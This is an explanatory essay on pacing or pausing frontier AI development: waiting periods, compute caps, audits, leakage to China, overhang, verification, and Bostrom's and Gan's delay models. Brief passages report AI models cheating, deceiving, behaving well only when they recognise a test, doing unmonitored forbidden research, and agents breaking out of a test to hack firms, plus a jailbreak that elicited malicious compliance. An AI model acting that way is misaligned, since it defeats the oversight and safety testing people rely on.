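However, the wait applies to every new model, so the delays add up. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude follow once self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would gain 84 days if all research stopped during them. Under the assumptions of the example above, they would gain only 28 days, and waits of 60 to 90 days would gain four to six months. Lifland's much more detailed model gives similar median delays, about 4 weeks and 3.5 to 5 months, to the arrival of AI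 that can do nearly all white-collar work.

An advantage of a waiting period is that it slows development most when new models speed up research most, and only a little if self-improvement turns out to be weak.

Postponing one training run gains much less time than the length of the delay, because researchers keep improving their methods in the meantime and can use the improvements when the run begins. In Lifland's model the gain is two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei calls six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, since a six-week delay could erase much of Anthropic's lead while hardly changing when dangerous AI arrives.

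### What the extra time would be for

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have made good use of it. The models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way, so studying them would have taught researchers little about preventing such behaviour. Today's models sometimes cheat and deceive, so researchers can change how they train a model and see whether it still misbehaves. Amodei believes that an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the danger, but none of Anthropic's own measures gains nearly that much time.

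The bacteria argument also applies to the present, because today's models may be as poor a guide to superintelligence as the models of 2023 were to today's. The AI Futures Project accepts a version of this objection to its own compute shares, which would gain time mostly while capabilities are still fairly low. Time gained later would be worth more, because researchers would have more capable models to study and to help them. But a government that waits for the ideal moment may miss it, and early practice would make later pacing easier.

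Interpretability researchers try to work out what is happening inside a model. Their work could help expose a model that behaves well only because it recognises a test. They can't say when their methods will become reliable, so a fixed-length pause might end before then.

Testing suits a waiting period better, because every new model needs it. During a two-week wait, evaluators could look for dangerous behaviour before the model began to influence its successors. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, argues more generally that developers need enough time at each stage to ensure that the AI they build next will be safe, and that AI can do some of that work.

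Public decisions take the longest. Amodei wants society to have more time to decide how to use AI, but the US government needed more than 14 months just to write its latest policy on dangerous pathogen research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes limiting the share of compute that companies spend on capability research. In a summary of the proposal, Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would gain a year. They don't expect that year to be enough to make AI safe, and would use it to put a more durable policy in place, such as an international agreement.

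However, more safety research doesn't always require a slowdown. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that shifts compute from its customers to safety research and leaves capability research at full speed. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the initial danger is smaller. Cutting capability research as well lowers the probability by no more than another percentage point. But Gan limits how long any capability may be delayed, so this result does not count against a halt of many years.

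### How to tell whether companies used the time

The simplest check on a slowdown is whether companies moved resources to safety. Dean and Larsen want each company to log what it uses its compute for and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An independent auditor would check the figures, and the company would describe a random sample of the projects it did not count as capability research. In their example of a company that isn't pacing, 64 percent of compute goes to capability research and 4 percent to other research, which includes safety. If those shares stayed the same during a slowdown, the company would not be using the time for safety.

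Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that even a simple waiting period needs this kind of audit. Otherwise a company could let its new model do the forbidden research on unmonitored computers.

Moving people and compute to safety work does not guarantee results. Evaluators can test whether models misbehave less often, but a company could train a model to pass those tests without making it safer. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests that companies disclose whether they have trained models to appear safer than they are. Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, according to Parekh. The number does not show how serious the problems were, how many remain or whether Anthropic needed the delay to fix them.

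Amodei says Anthropic will extend its postponement if it isn't satisfied with its safety progress by January. That leaves the company to judge its own work. If it published its criteria for restarting, outside evaluators could check whether it had met them. The geneticists at Asilomar settled their conditions before resuming work.

### Pacing or a full halt

Supporters of pacing argue that no company can realistically slow down much alone, so all of them must do it together. The lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws wrote in September that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026).

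Häggström thinks pacing is far too weak. He compares AI companies to someone driving towards the Grand Canyon in thick fog at 90 kilometres an hour. He says the driver should stop, and likens Anthropic's 14 days to slowing to 85. Lifland also wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by a serious attempt to negotiate an international slowdown with China. If the negotiations failed, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without falling behind. Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, far longer than one country could gain alone.

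Amodei replies that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, people would lose its benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that careful work can make the risks very small.

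The disagreement is mainly about how hard alignment is. If it mostly means finding and fixing faults in successive models, an extra year or two could make a big difference. If it requires a scientific breakthrough, a company that paces itself may still reach dangerous AI before anyone makes that breakthrough. Neither side has strong evidence, because nobody has yet aligned an AI more capable than its makers in every field.

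### Self-interest, lost benefits and feasibility

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning that a company shapes regulation to serve its own interests. Amodei answered earlier charges of this kind in August. According to Fortune (2026), he said that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones, and that many rules it has favoured exempt companies below a certain revenue or spending on training. This answers the charge well where small companies are concerned, but less well for Anthropic's closest competitors, because if all the leaders have to slow down equally, whichever is ahead may find it easier to stay there.

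In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown, and questions whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Amodei's November plan partly answers this by giving enforcement to the government. Other critics see calls for a slowdown as publicity more than restraint, and Gizmodo wrote that they let companies look like champions of safety without having to do much. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced the six-week postponement. That suggests investors did not expect the postponement to cost much, though a single day's trading is weak evidence. Motives matter more when deciding whether to trust voluntary promises than when judging a law that would bind Anthropic too.

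Slowing AI also delays its benefits. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. People could keep using the AI they already have, and in Dean and Larsen's example, pacing would raise the share of compute that serves customers from 19 to 51 percent. The delay would hurt people who need something that only a later model can do.

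Many critics doubt that a slowdown will happen. In June, Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* quoted one who saw "zero chance" of it, partly because they believed Elon Musk would never slow down. Three months later, Musk responded favourably to Amodei's September essay, as Karpf reports, although praising a proposal is much easier than slowing down. Jensen Huang, the head of chipmaker Nvidia, opposed the proposal. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, according to Parekh's *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026), but a bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

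Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks that governments will eventually try to pace AI but that nobody yet knows what this would involve. He warns that politicians will adopt a flawed version if nobody works out the details first. An American law would also leave Chinese developers free to continue, though Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States has room to slow down because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China.

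## What rivals and stored progress could take back from an AI slowdown

For two decades, governments that put a price on carbon have faced the problem that companies elsewhere are free to keep emitting. Economists have tried to measure how much of the reduction in emissions this offsets.

### Leakage from carbon prices

The leakage rate compares the extra emissions outside the area with a carbon price to the cut inside it:

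leakage rate = rise in emissions outside / fall in emissions inside

Suppose a carbon price leads European mills to make 500,000 tonnes less steel. At 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, they emit 1 million tonnes less. Foreign mills replace 200,000 tonnes of the steel but emit 2.5 tonnes for each one, so their emissions rise by 500,000 tonnes. This offsets half of the European cut, a leakage rate of 50 percent. If foreign mills replaced all the steel, the rate would be 125 percent, and the carbon price would raise global emissions.

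Emissions leak partly because buyers switch to imports and companies build their next plants abroad. They also leak because world fuel prices fall when Europe burns less coal and oil, so other countries burn more. Technology can reduce leakage, since foreign companies may adopt cleaner methods that European companies developed in response to a carbon price.

*Would Border Carbon Adjustments Prevent Carbon Leakage and Heavy Industry Competitiveness Losses?* (Branger and Quirion, 2014) combined 25 studies, most of them based on economic models. Estimated leakage rates ranged from 5 to 25 percent, with an average of 14 percent. A few models give far higher figures. Mustafa Babiker's 2005 model, which assumed that heavy industry could relocate easily, produced a rate of 130 percent.

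Studies of the EU's carbon market, which opened in 2005, have found little sign of relocation. *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?* (Naegele and Zaklan, 2019) found no evidence of it in trade flows. *Searching for Carbon Leaks in Multinational Companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2022) studied more than 1,100 companies and found no evidence that they had moved emissions out of Europe between 2007 and 2014. But a permit cost less than €10 a tonne for much of the 2010s, and the EU gave exposed industries many permits free. Neither study could detect leakage through world fuel prices. *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2015) did find an effect from the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. Countries with binding targets imported about 8 percent more carbon, embodied in goods, from countries without them.

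Since January 2026 the EU has applied a border charge to imports of steel, cement, aluminium, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. Importers owe the EU's carbon price on the emissions from making these goods, minus any carbon price the producer has already paid. In the studies that Branger and Quirion combined, border charges lowered average leakage from 14 to 6 percent. Border charges cannot stop leakage through fuel prices.

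### How far behind China is

Unlike a cut in emissions, a halt by the leader in a race gains at most the runner-up's lag. If China was nine months behind and kept its pace while the United States halted AI development, the results would be:

| Length of US halt | Time gained | Share of the halt that leaks | Who leads afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 0% | US, by 6 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 0% | US, by 3 months |
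| 12 months | 9 months | 25% | China, by 3 months |
| 24 months | 9 months | 63% | China, by 15 months |

A short slowdown therefore uses up some of the lead but loses no time to leakage, while a long one stops gaining time once the rival catches up.

Most published estimates of the lag measure how long ago American models performed as well as the best Chinese ones do now. By this measure, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of 7 months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of 4 to 14. But the effect of a halt depends on how long China would need to reach the present American level, which is harder to estimate.

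*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), calculates the gap between Chinese and American models in two ways. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, matched American models from about 4.4 to 5.3 months earlier. The paper also projects when China would match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. The trends of the two fastest-improving Chinese companies give late December, almost nine months after the announcement, and China's overall trend gives March 2027, or 11 months after. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of the model from 24 February, so the true gap may be about six weeks longer.

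The size of the gap also depends on the test. On an index weighted towards everyday coding and office tasks, Kimi K3 was only about a month and a half behind. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford's AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3 percent and called that the lowest on record. The April figure was lower, so the two probably rest on different measures. A small difference in scores can still take many months to close.

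Development would continue outside China too. If only one American company slowed down, its American competitors could overtake it within months. Developers anywhere can also build on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best of these had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January.

### Chips and copying

The United States has a much larger lead in compute than in models. Just Security cites an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis that put the US share of the world's high-end AI compute at about 74 percent. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that argues for tighter limits on China, cites an estimate that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Feith (2026) testified to the Senate that China's best chips were falling further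 behind, largely because of American and allied export controls.

Chinese companies have stayed closer than these figures suggest, partly by using American chips. The controls cover the sale of chips but not remote access to them, and Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their main models in data centres in Southeast Asia. American prosecutors have also charged three people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China.

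Chinese companies have also learned from American models through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that distillation is often legitimate. Google, for example, distils its own large models into cheaper ones, and academics use the method in research. The dispute is over companies that get around access rules to copy a competitor. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of doing so through thousands of fraudulent accounts. In September three US security agencies made a similar accusation, which China's commerce ministry called groundless. Outsiders don't know how much distillation has helped these companies.

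Anthropic thinks that closing these routes could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months. If so, American companies could halt for a year without China overtaking them. But Anthropic would benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competition, and it assumes that controls would work much better than they have so far.

Chip controls can also lead a rival to depend less on imported chips. Chan told a House committee in April that Chinese companies had responded to the chip shortage by making their models more efficient, and that China was trying to build nearly every part of the chip supply chain at home. If China succeeds, the United States will lose much of its power to slow Chinese AI by withholding chips.

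### The argument that slowing alone hands over the lead

President Trump opposes a slowdown because it would let China catch up, according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. Axios reports that many in American AI companies and government share this fear. Their argument runs as follows:

1. If American companies slow down alone, Chinese companies will keep their pace.
2. The Chinese will catch up before the Americans have made AI much safer.
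3. They will then build dangerous AI with no more care than the Americans would have taken.
4. A Chinese lead would also do great harm in itself.
5. The United States cannot persuade China to slow down too.

If all this is true, slowing down alone gains little safety and gives up a valuable lead.

Whether China would catch up during a slowdown depends on how long it lasts. The waiting periods of 60 to 90 days per model that Amodei proposes would gain four to six months in total, which is shorter than a nine-month lead over China. They would still use up about half of that lead or more, leaving less room for any later slowdown. A halt of several years would very probably outlast the lead.

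As evidence that Chinese companies would take no more care, Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results by 2025. In a US government test that used a common trick for bypassing safeguards, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek obeyed 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. This is good evidence about misuse, but it shows less about whether a company can keep control of its own AI. An American company failed to do so in July, when its agents broke out of a test and hacked other firms.

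Amodei has written that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger" to the world. Anthropic's main reasons are that AI could automate repression and strengthen China's armed forces. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei has asserted this danger more than demonstrated it. Bauschard asks how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. If AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh all of these, it isn't clear that the United States would still control it, so being first would be worth much less than being ready.

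China's public response to Amodei's September essay seems at first to support the claim that China will not slow down. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". According to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

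But the newspaper was objecting to containment. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the essay asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States was also restricting China's compute. China has also complained about the EU's border charge, but that charge applies the same carbon price to foreign and European producers, whereas export controls restrict only the rival.

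Two weeks later, Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, met in Washington. They agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and scheduled talks on AI for November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). Xi said that AI must develop under human control (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’*). Neither leader promised to slow down. Because Trump opposes a slowdown, China has not had to respond to an American offer to slow down equally. Its refusal to accept Amodei's terms is therefore weak evidence of how it would respond to such an offer.

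### Whether followers slow down too

The argument's most doubtful assumption may be that Chinese companies would keep their pace. A follower can copy methods that already work, train on the leader's outputs and use the leader's models as research tools. If American companies stopped producing anything new, Chinese companies would eventually have to develop new methods themselves.

Suppose American companies are 12 months from a dangerous level of AI and halt for 24 months. Chinese companies reach the present American level in month 9, and must then make the last 12 months' worth of progress by themselves. At full speed they would reach the dangerous level in month 21, and the halt would have gained nine months. If they could manage only three-quarters of that speed without a leader to follow, they would get there in month 25, and the gain would be 13 months. At half speed, the halt would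 gain 21 of its 24 months.

Chinese companies have improved faster than American ones on some tests since autumn 2025, despite having less compute. The analyst scaling01 suggests this may be because following is easier than leading, but also mentions luck, tests that are easy to train for, and the choice of China's two fastest companies for the comparison. Nobody has yet observed what Chinese developers do when American developers stop.

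Rivals might even speed up. A chance to take the lead could persuade the Chinese government to spend much more on AI, as Iraq did on its nuclear program after Israel bombed its reactor. And rivals' dependence on the leader slows them only after they have used up what the leader has already released, so it does little for a slowdown of a few months.

Export controls would also weaken the argument that an American slowdown would slow China too. Stopping distillation would increase China's lag, but it would also make Chinese companies less dependent on American progress, so they would slow down less when American companies did.

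### Progress stored up during a pause

Even if every country paused, some of the time gained could be lost afterwards. Chips and training methods might keep improving while nobody was allowed to train a better model. Researchers call this stored progress an overhang. When the pause ended, developers could use all these improvements at once, and AI might suddenly become much more capable, leaving evaluators less time to study it at each level.

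Suppose the compute used for the largest training run grows fourfold a year, while better methods triple what developers can do with each unit of it. The second figure is close to an estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, that methods halved the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months. Together these give a twelvefold gain in effective compute each year. After a two-year pause on large training runs, the results would depend on what else had stopped:

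| What continues during the pause | Jump in effective compute afterwards | Time taken back | Net time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and methods at full speed | 144-fold | 24 months | None |
| Methods at full speed, no added compute | 9-fold | 11 months | 13 months |
| Methods at half speed, no added compute | 3-fold | 5 months | 19 months |

The example assumes that developers can use the stored progress immediately, although a large training run takes months. Even in the worst case, AI would only catch up to where it would have been without the pause, much as temperatures would after solar geoengineering stopped. But two years of progress would arrive within a few months.

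The worst case is also unlikely, because companies buy chips to train and sell better models. If they could not release those models, investors would probably pay for fewer data centres. Anthropic adds that finding better methods takes a lot of compute, because researchers must test their ideas in experiments. A pause that limited those experiments as well as the final training run would leave much less stored progress.

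In 2023 Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts looked for overhangs in the history of other technologies and found no clear example (*Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*). The land speed record comes fairly close. A piston-engined car reached 634 kilometres an hour in 1947, and nobody went faster until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile improved jet engines for aircraft, and by the end of 1965 jet-powered cars had raised the record to 967, roughly where the pace of the 20 years before 1947 would have put it. But no rule had stopped anyone from building a faster car, and the jump came from a different kind of engine.

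The lack of examples is a reason not to assume a large jump is inevitable, but it isn't strong evidence that AI would avoid one, because governments have rarely stopped a technology while its main inputs kept improving. Iran's nuclear programme is a partial example, because limited centrifuge research continued under the 2015 agreement and helped the programme rebound afterwards.

Later research on AI is mixed. In Lifland's model, stored improvements in methods cancel nearly all of Anthropic's six-week postponement. But Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, traced most of the gains from better methods between 2012 and 2023 to changes that help large models much more than small ones. If that still holds, a limit on compute also reduces what developers can gain from stored methods. Keeping the limit in place and raising it gradually would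 spread out the remaining jump.

### What rivals would have to show each other

John Strand, a security specialist quoted by TechRadar, said that slowing down works only if each side believes the other will do it too. To believe that, each country would need evidence of how many advanced chips the other had, where they were, and whether they were being used to train new models or serve customers. It would also need to know that the other was not continuing development abroad or at hidden sites.

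Chips are a natural place to start, because few companies make the most advanced ones, and large data centres use so much power that they are hard to hide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty for a halt, relies on tracking them. The paper says the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but concedes that better methods could weaken it and that the political will does not yet exist. Smuggling makes the task harder, since inspectors would first have to account for chips already missing from official records.

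Inspectors would also have to check how a country was using its chips without learning military secrets or how to copy its models. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* includes faster work on verification technology for parties that distrust each other. It also recommends extending the American lead to gain time to manage risks, which China may see as a reason not to cooperate.

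Verification must also be fast. If a violation took six months to discover and the other side was only three months ahead, the cheater could overtake it before anyone noticed. Inspectors would need to find a large violation within weeks, and the other government would need to know how it would respond.

The two countries would still have to decide what counts as slowing down equally. The United States would keep its advantage of about nine to one if both cut the compute they use for research by the same percentage, but would lose it if both accepted the same absolute limit.

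## Models of how long advanced AI should be delayed

If the United States and China agreed to slow AI down, they would still have to decide for how long. Nick Bostrom and the economist Li Gan have each modelled that decision. Their models share a basic rule, but Bostrom's usually favours a short pause at the last moment, while Gan's favours pausing early.

### When another month of waiting pays

Waiting pays for as long as another month of preparation removes more risk than the month of waiting does harm. Let A be the danger still ahead, m the share of it that a month of preparation removes, and w the harm done by a month of waiting. Another month is worthwhile if

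m × A > w

Both sides must be in the same unit. If only catastrophe counts, A is the total remaining hazard and w is the state hazard of the extra month.

Suppose the remaining hazard is 0.50, which gives a 39 percent probability of catastrophe. Each month of preparation removes 4 percent of the remaining hazard, and each month of waiting adds a separate hazard of 0.005. The first month removes 0.02, four times what it adds, but each later month removes less. After 34 months the remaining hazard is about 0.125, and another month would remove slightly less than the 0.005 it adds, so waiting longer would increase the total hazard. By then the wait has added 0.17, so the total is about 0.295 and the probability of catastrophe is 26 percent.

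Waiting is no longer worthwhile once the hazard A falls to w/m, whatever its starting value. If the hazard had started at 1.0, the best wait would be 17 months longer but would still end when the hazard reached 0.125.

The rule works badly when the benefits of preparation come all at once. An unfinished treaty removes no danger, so every month of negotiation except the last would look wasted. People also have to agree on what counts as harm. Besides danger, w could include deaths from diseases that AI would have cured, or services that customers go without.

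### The 97 percent threshold

Bostrom considers only the interests of people now alive, and begins with a choice between launching superintelligence at once and never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left. Superintelligence might lead to medicine that keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. In rich countries, about 0.07 percent of 20-year-olds die each year. If that rate stayed constant throughout life, a person would live another 1,400 years on average.

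If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises average remaining life when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

Launching therefore raises life expectancy if the chance of success, 1 − x, exceeds 40/1,400, or 2.9 percent. This means the risk of extinction, x, must be below about 97 percent.

The threshold is so high because the calculation assumes that superintelligence would make the average remaining life 35 times as long. It falls to 33 percent if superintelligence extends that average only from 40 years to 60. The calculation also assumes that people are indifferent to risk, but Bostrom accepts that few would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately.

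### Adding time and safety progress

In the next model, people can postpone the launch while safety research reduces the risk. Let p be the current risk that a launch kills everyone and r the rate at which research lowers it. People die at a rate m₀ of 1/40 a year before a successful launch and m₁ of 1/1,400 a year after it. Waiting stops paying when

r × p = m₀ × (1 − p) − m₁

The left side is the risk that another year of research removes. The right side is the harm of waiting, which is mainly the chance of dying that year. That chance counts only to the extent that the launch would have succeeded, because a failed launch would have killed the person anyway. The small term m₁ is credit for the extra year lived before the launch.

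If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the first year of waiting removes about 5 percentage points of risk and costs a little over 1. After 9.4 years the risk is down to 19 percent, another year would remove and cost about 2 points, and the model recommends launching. Rearranging the equation gives the risk at which waiting stops paying:

p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

| Fall in risk per year | Risk at which to launch | Best wait from 20% risk | Best wait from 50% | Best wait from 80% |
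|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

In the model, launching early is better when safety progress is either very slow or very fast. At 1 percent a year, a year's wait lowers a 50 percent risk by only half a point, while the deaths during that year do as much harm as adding more than a point of risk. At 90 percent a year, research removes nearly all the risk within two years. The longest waits are best when progress is between these extremes or the initial risk is extremely high. If the risk is 99 percent and research does nothing to reduce it, the best choice in the model is never to launch.

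Bostrom then tests other ways of valuing a long life. If the initial risk is 50 percent and halves each year, the best wait is between 3.2 and 3.9 years in all the main versions. If the risk falls by only 1 percent a year, the best wait depends heavily on how life is valued. Launching now is best until each future year is valued 3 percent less than the one before, which makes the best wait 29 years. Launching now becomes best again if life after the launch is twice as good, and the best wait is 4.4 years if extra years matter less to someone who already has many. The claim that long delays are rarely best is therefore much more secure if safety research lowers risk quickly.

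The model also overstates how many people would die during a short wait. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8 percent of the world's population. The model uses 2.5 percent because it spreads deaths evenly around a 40-year average, whereas many people now alive are young and will die much later. At 0.8 percent, the 9.4-year wait in the example becomes about 20 years. The correct wait is somewhat shorter than 20 years, since death rates would rise as today's population aged.

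### Why Bostrom prefers a short pause late

The models so far assume that safety research advances at a steady pace. Bostrom expects it to speed up once developers have a system that is ready to launch, because they could then study the actual system and use it to help with the research. He expects progress to slow again soon afterward, as the easiest problems run out.

In the paper's main scenarios, research lowers the risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first three and a half months after such a system exists, and 25 percent a year for the next 12 months. Over the two periods, it removes almost half the risk. In some scenarios, earlier research lowers the risk by 5 percent a year, which would remove about 6 percent over the same length of time.

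Suppose superintelligence is five years away, research removes 5 percent of the risk each year until then, and the initial risk is 50 percent. The best pause after the system is ready lasts 1.3 years. If people could also speed up development, the best strategy in the model would be to skip the five years entirely and then pause for 1.3 years, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". At an initial risk of 80 percent, speeding up is no longer part of the best strategy, and the best pause grows to 2.2 years.

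Bostrom also models safety tests. A fixed pause lasts equally long whatever researchers learn, but a policy that responds to tests allows an early launch if the system keeps passing and a longer delay if it keeps failing. Such a policy helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

The advice to hurry depends heavily on the assumed size of the expected burst of safety progress. Bostrom also warns that a pause could come too early and discredit later ones, or become permanent. It could become permanent if the people with the most influence are always fairly young and healthy, because each new group might prefer to wait a few more decades.

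### Whose lives count

The model counts only people now alive, so it treats human extinction as no worse than the deaths of everyone on Earth today. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that this leaves out future generations, whom he and many others care about. On the forum LessWrong, where Bostrom posted the paper, a commenter called habryka argues that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality.

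Bostrom had once reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He argued that if all possible future lives count, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years, because galaxies last for billions of years and 1 percent of a billion years is 10 million (Bostrom 2003). Any delay people could realistically cause would last years or decades, so on this view safety should always come before speed.

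The two papers disagree less than they seem to. The 2003 paper already noted that someone who cares mainly about existing people should put more emphasis on speed, and the 2026 paper analyzes that case. Bostrom told the forum that he would not argue that this view is correct, only that it may be part of a more plausible one. He added that governments behave more as if they cared about their current citizens than as if all possible future people counted equally. Habryka replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

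Even modest concern for future people considerably lengthens the acceptable delay. One commenter supposed that people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for all future generations. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth of its value each year, Bostrom's formula then allows a wait of almost 11 years instead of 8 months. The risk at launch is then 6 percent instead of 19 percent.

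### Long lives, consent and policy

Assuming a much smaller gain in lifespan also lengthens the best wait, even if future people do not count. If a successful launch extended the average remaining life from 40 years to 60 instead of 1,400, the best wait in the earlier example would be 19.5 years instead of 9.4, and the risk at launch would be 6 percent. Progress against ageing by other means would also justify a longer wait, as Bostrom agrees, because fewer people would die in the meantime. Another commenter, cousin_it, pointed out that the model leaves out outcomes worse than death, such as a few powerful people using obedient AI to dominate everyone else forever.

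Jan Kulveit objected on the forum that counting healthy years leaves out other things people want, such as a world that does not end and that they can understand. Kulveit also thought the comparison with surgery gave the patient no say. Häggström notes that the paper never mentions consent, and would require it from a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom replied that a patient can make the final decision and still want someone to analyse the options, and that the decision about AI will probably not come from an ideally legitimate process.

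Both critics expect people to misuse the paper. Häggström accuses Bostrom of a "motte-and-bailey" tactic, making a bold claim but retreating to a modest one when challenged. He says the thought of policymakers reading the paper gives him nightmares, and he worried that it would encourage Amodei to race ahead. Amodei has since proposed slowing down. Bostrom accepts that people may quote the paper misleadingly, but points out that it says its analysis does not by itself support any policy. That disclaimer is clear, but the paper also states without qualification that developing superintelligence is like surgery for a fatal condition. The comparison holds only for readers who already accept that the survival of humanity has no value beyond the lives of people now alive.

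### A cap on danger and a limit on delay

Gan uses a model to ask whether a regulator that makes two promises can keep both, rather than to find a single best date.

The regulator promises that the hazard will never exceed a monthly cap. In Gan's main scenario, the cap is 0.0492 for three companies combined, or about a 4.8 percent chance of catastrophe each month. The regulator also promises that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late, roughly the time a rival would need to catch up. Gan does not model how the rival would react.

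Whether the regulator can keep both promises depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody knows. Without any safety research, operating the final model would carry a hazard about 57 times the cap, so researchers would have to halve the hazard almost six times. At the productivity Gan assumes, using all of a company's compute for safety research would halve it every 2.9 months, so the work would take at least 17.2 months. Development takes 18 months at full speed and may take up to 12 more, which gives researchers at most 30 months. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, 30 months is too short, and the regulator cannot keep both promises under any policy.

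Gan then describes a policy that works if productivity is at least 69 percent of the assumed level:

1. For 12 months, the company uses all its compute for safety research and does not make its models more capable.
2. Its compute quadruples during that year, so it can then repeat its original development path with 12.5 percent of its compute instead of 50 percent.
3. It uses everything else for safety research until development is complete in month 30.

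At full speed, the probability of catastrophe in this scenario is 75 percent. Under this policy, it is 2 percent if safety research is as productive as assumed, and 8 percent if research is only 69 percent as productive. Gan's results do not establish whether any policy could keep the probability to 8 percent with productivity between 57 and 69 percent of the assumed level, while still keeping it to 2 percent at the assumed level.

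Customers would get no AI services for the first 30 months, but would lose only 13 percent of the services' value over five years because they become much more valuable in the later years. The company would have to double its compute every six months during those 30 months with no revenue from customers. Gan acknowledges that compute grows in the model regardless of the rule, and this may be the least realistic part of the policy.

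If the regulator could be sure that safety research was at least as productive as assumed, a milder version would be enough. The company would spend 7.5 months on safety research and then give customers 39 percent of its compute while development continued. Customers would lose 4.1 percent of the five-year value, and the probability of catastrophe would be 8 percent.

### Which of Gan's inputs are judgments

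The 75 percent probability of catastrophe, the 18 months of development and the one-year limit on delay come from an example by the AI Futures Project, as does the judgment that close regulation would lower the probability to about 40 percent. For a 12-month pause to lower it that far, a month of research at the usual share of compute has to remove 8.3 percent of all later danger, and nobody has measured how much it removes.

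Gan chose other inputs for illustration, including how fast compute grows and how the danger divides between state and step hazard. The 75 percent probability is much higher than many estimates. Gan cites surveys in which the typical AI researcher gave 5 to 10 percent, though such estimates cover different outcomes and periods. A lower starting probability would not change the productivity thresholds if the regulator lowered the monthly cap in proportion, but the policy would then prevent far less danger for the same loss of services.

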